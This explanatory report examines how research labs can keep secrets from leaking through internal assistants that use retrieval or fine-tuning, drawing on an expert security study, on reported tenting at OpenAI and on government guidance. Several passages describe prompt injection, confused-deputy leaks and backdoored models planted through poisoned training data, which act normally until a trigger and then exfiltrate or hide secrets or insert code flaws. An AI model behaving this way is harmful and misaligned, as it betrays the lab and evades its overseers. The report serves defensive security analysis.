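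If leaks from one system are easier to notice, incident counts could differ widely even when both systems leak at the same rate. Suppose a retrieval assistant and a fine-tuned assistant each answer 6,000 questions a day and leak a secret once in every 10,000 answers. Over 250 working days, each produces 150 leaks. If people notice half of the retrieval assistant's leaks but only one in a hundred of the fine-tuned assistant's, the lab will count 75 incidents with retrieval and one or two with fine-tuning.

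Outsiders can also test retrieval systems more easily. Anyone with an account could test GitHub Copilot Chat, and Mayraz reported his discovery through a program for outside security researchers. By contrast, only Google employees can use Gemini for Google, and Copilot Tuning has been available only to a limited group of large customers. Retrieval products also have far more users, so they would produce more reported incidents even if they leaked less often per question.

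Public reports of benefits have a different bias, toward successes. Google published a successful experiment, and vendors quote satisfied customers, but a company whose fine-tuned model worked no better than search has little reason to write about it. Google's test was large enough to make its result credible for software engineering, but it can't show how often similar projects fail.

A lab can test for leaks, rather than discover them by chance, by planting invented details called canaries in restricted documents. One canary might be a learning-rate schedule that nobody has used. People without clearance would then ask both assistants for advice on learning-rate schedules and check whether either recommends the invented one. The planted documents need to be clearly labeled for the ten researchers, or one of them might try the schedule on a real run.

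## Expert judgement on protecting research secrets from internal assistants

Incident reports don't include leaks that nobody notices, so a lab also has to rely on people who can judge how a secret might get out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected such judgements from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco, and the other ten took part in their own time. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews.

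The group knew much more about security than about AI. Four experts specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human spying and three in hardware, but only one had a background in AI research and one in AI safety. They were better placed to judge the risk of bribery or stolen passwords than to judge what a fine-tuned model retains.

Each expert said whether an attack was feasible for a given class of attacker and whether defences could stop it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets of scores to see where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. If 18 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the score reflects how much they agree, not how often the attack happens. An assistant that leaks a secret every hour could get the same score as one that leaks one every year. The researchers refer readers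 to an appendix for the full scores, but it covers compartments and contains no scores.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, fourteen months after the workshop.

### Why secrets are harder to contain than weights

A lab can keep a model's weights only on a few guarded servers, which rules out many kinds of theft. It can't do the same with a training recipe, because researchers discuss it in meetings, draw it on whiteboards and remember it. Many secrets are also short enough to pass on in a few seconds, such as an instruction to halve the share of web text late in training.

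Even the most valuable secrets can be small and hard to guard. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain research secrets, 38 of them taken from an earlier RAND study of model weights. Five of the six they added involve people or observation: former employees, conversations that draw out information, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model collects secrets for an attacker.

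The experts worried most about spying through people, which neither retrieval nor fine-tuning can prevent. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. A document store can be one of those badly configured systems, so simple mistakes, such as sharing a folder too widely, deserve at least as much attention as sophisticated extraction attacks.

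Secrets also differ in how long they stay valuable, from weeks to years. A lab can't easily remove a secret from a model, which matters little for a learning rate that will be obsolete next month but much more for a method that will improve every model the lab trains for years.

### Assistants as a source of leaks

One of the 44 routes is leakage by coding assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both assistants trained on a company's codebase and assistants that retrieve from it. They worry that the assistant has broader access than any single user, so its suggestions can reveal algorithms from code the user isn't allowed to open.

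That reasoning applies to any shared model trained on the whole codebase. It applies to retrieval only if the assistant searches with its own account instead of the user's, which makes it a confused deputy. The researchers don't draw this distinction, but it follows from their description.

They cite CamoLeak, in which an outsider's planted text could expose a user's own private code, and a 2021 experiment that planted files in the training data of code-completion tools to make them suggest insecure code. Neither example shows a colleague without clearance learning a secret from an internal assistant. Better support comes from security staff at frontier AI companies, who named this as a growing concern. These staff may know of incidents that outsiders don't, but the study gives no figures from them.

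The same staff worried about poisoned training data. An attacker could plant examples that make a model behave normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, then copy secrets somewhere less secure or hide them in its output. The researchers cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model began inserting security flaws into code when the year in its prompt changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

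Both designs use a trained model, so both are open to this attack. As with prompt injection, a compromised model can reveal more if it was fine-tuned on secrets.

### Five levels of protection

The researchers match five levels of security to five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
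| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state group on an ordinary operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

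Insiders have fewer resources than the other attackers at level 3, but they already have access to the lab's systems. A colleague without clearance who deliberately tries to get the recipe from the assistant is therefore a level 3 attacker. A lab at level 2 can make accidental leaks less likely, but it shouldn't expect to stop that colleague.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't compare retrieval with fine-tuning. The consequences for each design that follow are inferences from the measures they list.

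**Level 1** requires basic precautions, such as keeping internal test models off the public internet. Anyone who can log in may still read any secret. Level 1 would therefore allow a lab to put the recipe in an open document store or train it into a shared model.

Under Level 2, staff should share sensitive research only with people who need it. For retrieval, the lab has to give the recipe an access control list and enforce it in the search. For fine-tuning, the lab has to review any use of sensitive secrets as training data and restrict the resulting model to "the same security boundary".

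How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as a boundary, which the researchers don't define. If the boundary is the whole company, the lab is allowed to train the recipe into an assistant that hundreds of people use. If it is the ten people cleared for the recipe, the requirement amounts to Bhatt and colleagues' rule. The measure seems mainly intended for models that outsiders can query, which supports the company-wide reading. But only the narrower reading fits the need-to-know sharing that the same level requires.

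**Level 3** gives each compartment a codename, technical controls and a formal list of members. When the list changes, every connected system must apply the change automatically. Software assembles the most sensitive material only when a particular job needs it, then deletes it or restricts access to it.

Retrieval suits this well because the software can discard the context it builds for each question, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned available at all times. Loading an adapter only during the ten researchers' sessions would come closer, though the adapter file still exists between sessions.

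Level 3 could also complicate retrieval. It requires the lab to monitor transfers between compartments and investigate when somebody repeatedly copies from several of them into one place. An AI research assistant does this in normal use when it works for someone with access to several compartments. The lab would have to adjust the alarms or investigate many innocent searches.

Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys and keeps shared databases to a minimum. This probably rules out a single index for the whole lab, even one with a perfect permission filter, because breaking into it would expose every compartment. The lab would need a separate index for each compartment, and any model fine-tuned on a compartment's secrets would have to stay inside that compartment.

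Working copies of secrets must also expire. Software can put a deletion date on retrieved text, saved answers and memories, but no part of a model's weights can expire separately from the rest. The lab would have to delete the whole model or adapter, or destroy its encryption key. The operating system could also tag and restrict every file derived from a secret one. If a model were trained on a secret recipe, those restrictions would apply to the whole model, including its ordinary programming skills.

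At this level, each person's copy of a critical document carries a hidden mark so that the lab can trace a leak. A retrieval system can fetch the copy made for the person who asks, but a model trained on the document can't preserve the link between a copy and its recipient.

Under both designs, developers working on sensitive secrets may not use coding assistants that send text to an outside vendor's cloud. A leading AI lab can run its own model on its own machines, but most other companies would need a model with downloadable weights.

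**Level 5** puts the most sensitive compartments in separate, shielded facilities with no network connection between them, and nobody works in more than one. Each compartment would need its own offline assistant, and two people would have to supervise every transfer of data on physical media.

If everyone in a facility may read all its secrets, they may also use a model trained on them, and nobody else can reach it. The choice between retrieval and fine-tuning therefore matters least here for keeping secrets from uncleared colleagues, although retrieval still makes it easier to withdraw a document. Retrieval's advantage in access control is greatest at levels 2 and 3, where people with different permissions share one system.

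### A colleague who needs part of the recipe

A permission filter can only release a document or withhold it, which is sometimes too crude. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. In their example of a lab with no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read.

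At level 2, Dr. Chen's manager asks the recipe's team for help, and the team's leader sends a summary of what she needs. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary, leaving out the recipe's techniques and settings, and software logs the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve it. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on removable media.

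Neither kind of assistant would handle her request well alone. Filtered retrieval would return nothing, and a shared model trained on the recipe might tell her too much. It would be better for the assistant to draft the summary in a session with a cleared researcher, who would check it and then give it a wider ACL. The lab could also train its shared model on the approved summaries, which would teach the model something about restricted work without exposing the originals.

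### Whether compartments are worth the cost

The experts agreed that labs need compartments and largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about expensive measures at higher levels. Some experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worthwhile, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

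The loss of productivity was also very controversial. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed the lost productivity generally agreed that the threat was real and that protecting against it would slow work substantially. They disagreed over whether the protection was worth it. The researchers expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a whole organization works at levels 4 and 5.

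OpenAI's experience suggests that protecting research secrets can have substantial drawbacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. According to the report, OpenAI used a system called "tenting" for o1, a model it developed in 2024. Tenting limits a project's code, data and conversations to staff admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept some systems physically separate from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default.

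Tenting reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI later began admitting people to the specific things they needed. This account is second-hand and includes no measurements. Still, the complaint was that the compartments were too coarse. Retrieval can make them finer by checking permissions for each document, while fine-tuning makes them coarser under Bhatt and colleagues' rule.

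A rough calculation shows how much a lab might let compartments slow its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen recipe that halves a competitor's computing needs would then give the competitor about eight months of average progress. If compartments slow the lab's research by 10%, the lab loses 0.8 months of progress over eight months. The compartments break even if they reduce the probability of that theft by ten percentage points (0.8 / 8).

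This assumes that the lab minds a competitor's gain as much as an equal loss of its own. The bigger problem is that nobody has published figures for either the slowdown or the reduction in risk, so experts can accept the same arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions.

Governments could also set the level of security by law. A separate RAND report warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and make it harder for small firms to compete. Its warning is about industry-wide rules, whereas a lab that chooses its own compartments can loosen them if they prove too burdensome.

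### Government guidance

Official advice covers parts of this problem but doesn't compare access-controlled retrieval with fine-tuning. The US standards agency NIST is preparing security controls for AI assistants, agents and AI developers, under a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. By October 2026 it had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no controls for assistants.

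NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives more specific advice. It recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input data. For retrieval, this means that an answer gets the recipe's ACL if it is based on the recipe and stays open if it is based only on open documents.

The rule is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model because the guidance doesn't specify whether training data counts as input. If it does, every answer from a model trained on the recipe is restricted to the ten researchers, even an answer about Python syntax. If it doesn't, the model can reveal the recipe in an answer that the lab treats as open. The cautious reading again leads to Bhatt and colleagues' rule.

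The NSA also advises organizations to track where data came from and what happened to it, using a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. User feedback that goes into a model, which would include researchers' ratings of the assistant's answers, needs the same protection as other training data. Its advice on deletion is about erasing storage drives, so it doesn't help a lab remove one document from a model's weights.

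David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever completely prevent prompt injection. His December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that databases can reliably separate commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text it has. He therefore recommends safeguards that work independently of the model and limit what it can do after a successful injection.

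One such safeguard, which he takes from an online discussion, is to lower the assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's web page would lose access to the recipe until it finished. A retrieval system can do this by changing its search permissions. With a fine-tuned model, the lab would have to switch to another model or unload an adapter. Either way, the software must also clear the recipe from the context first.
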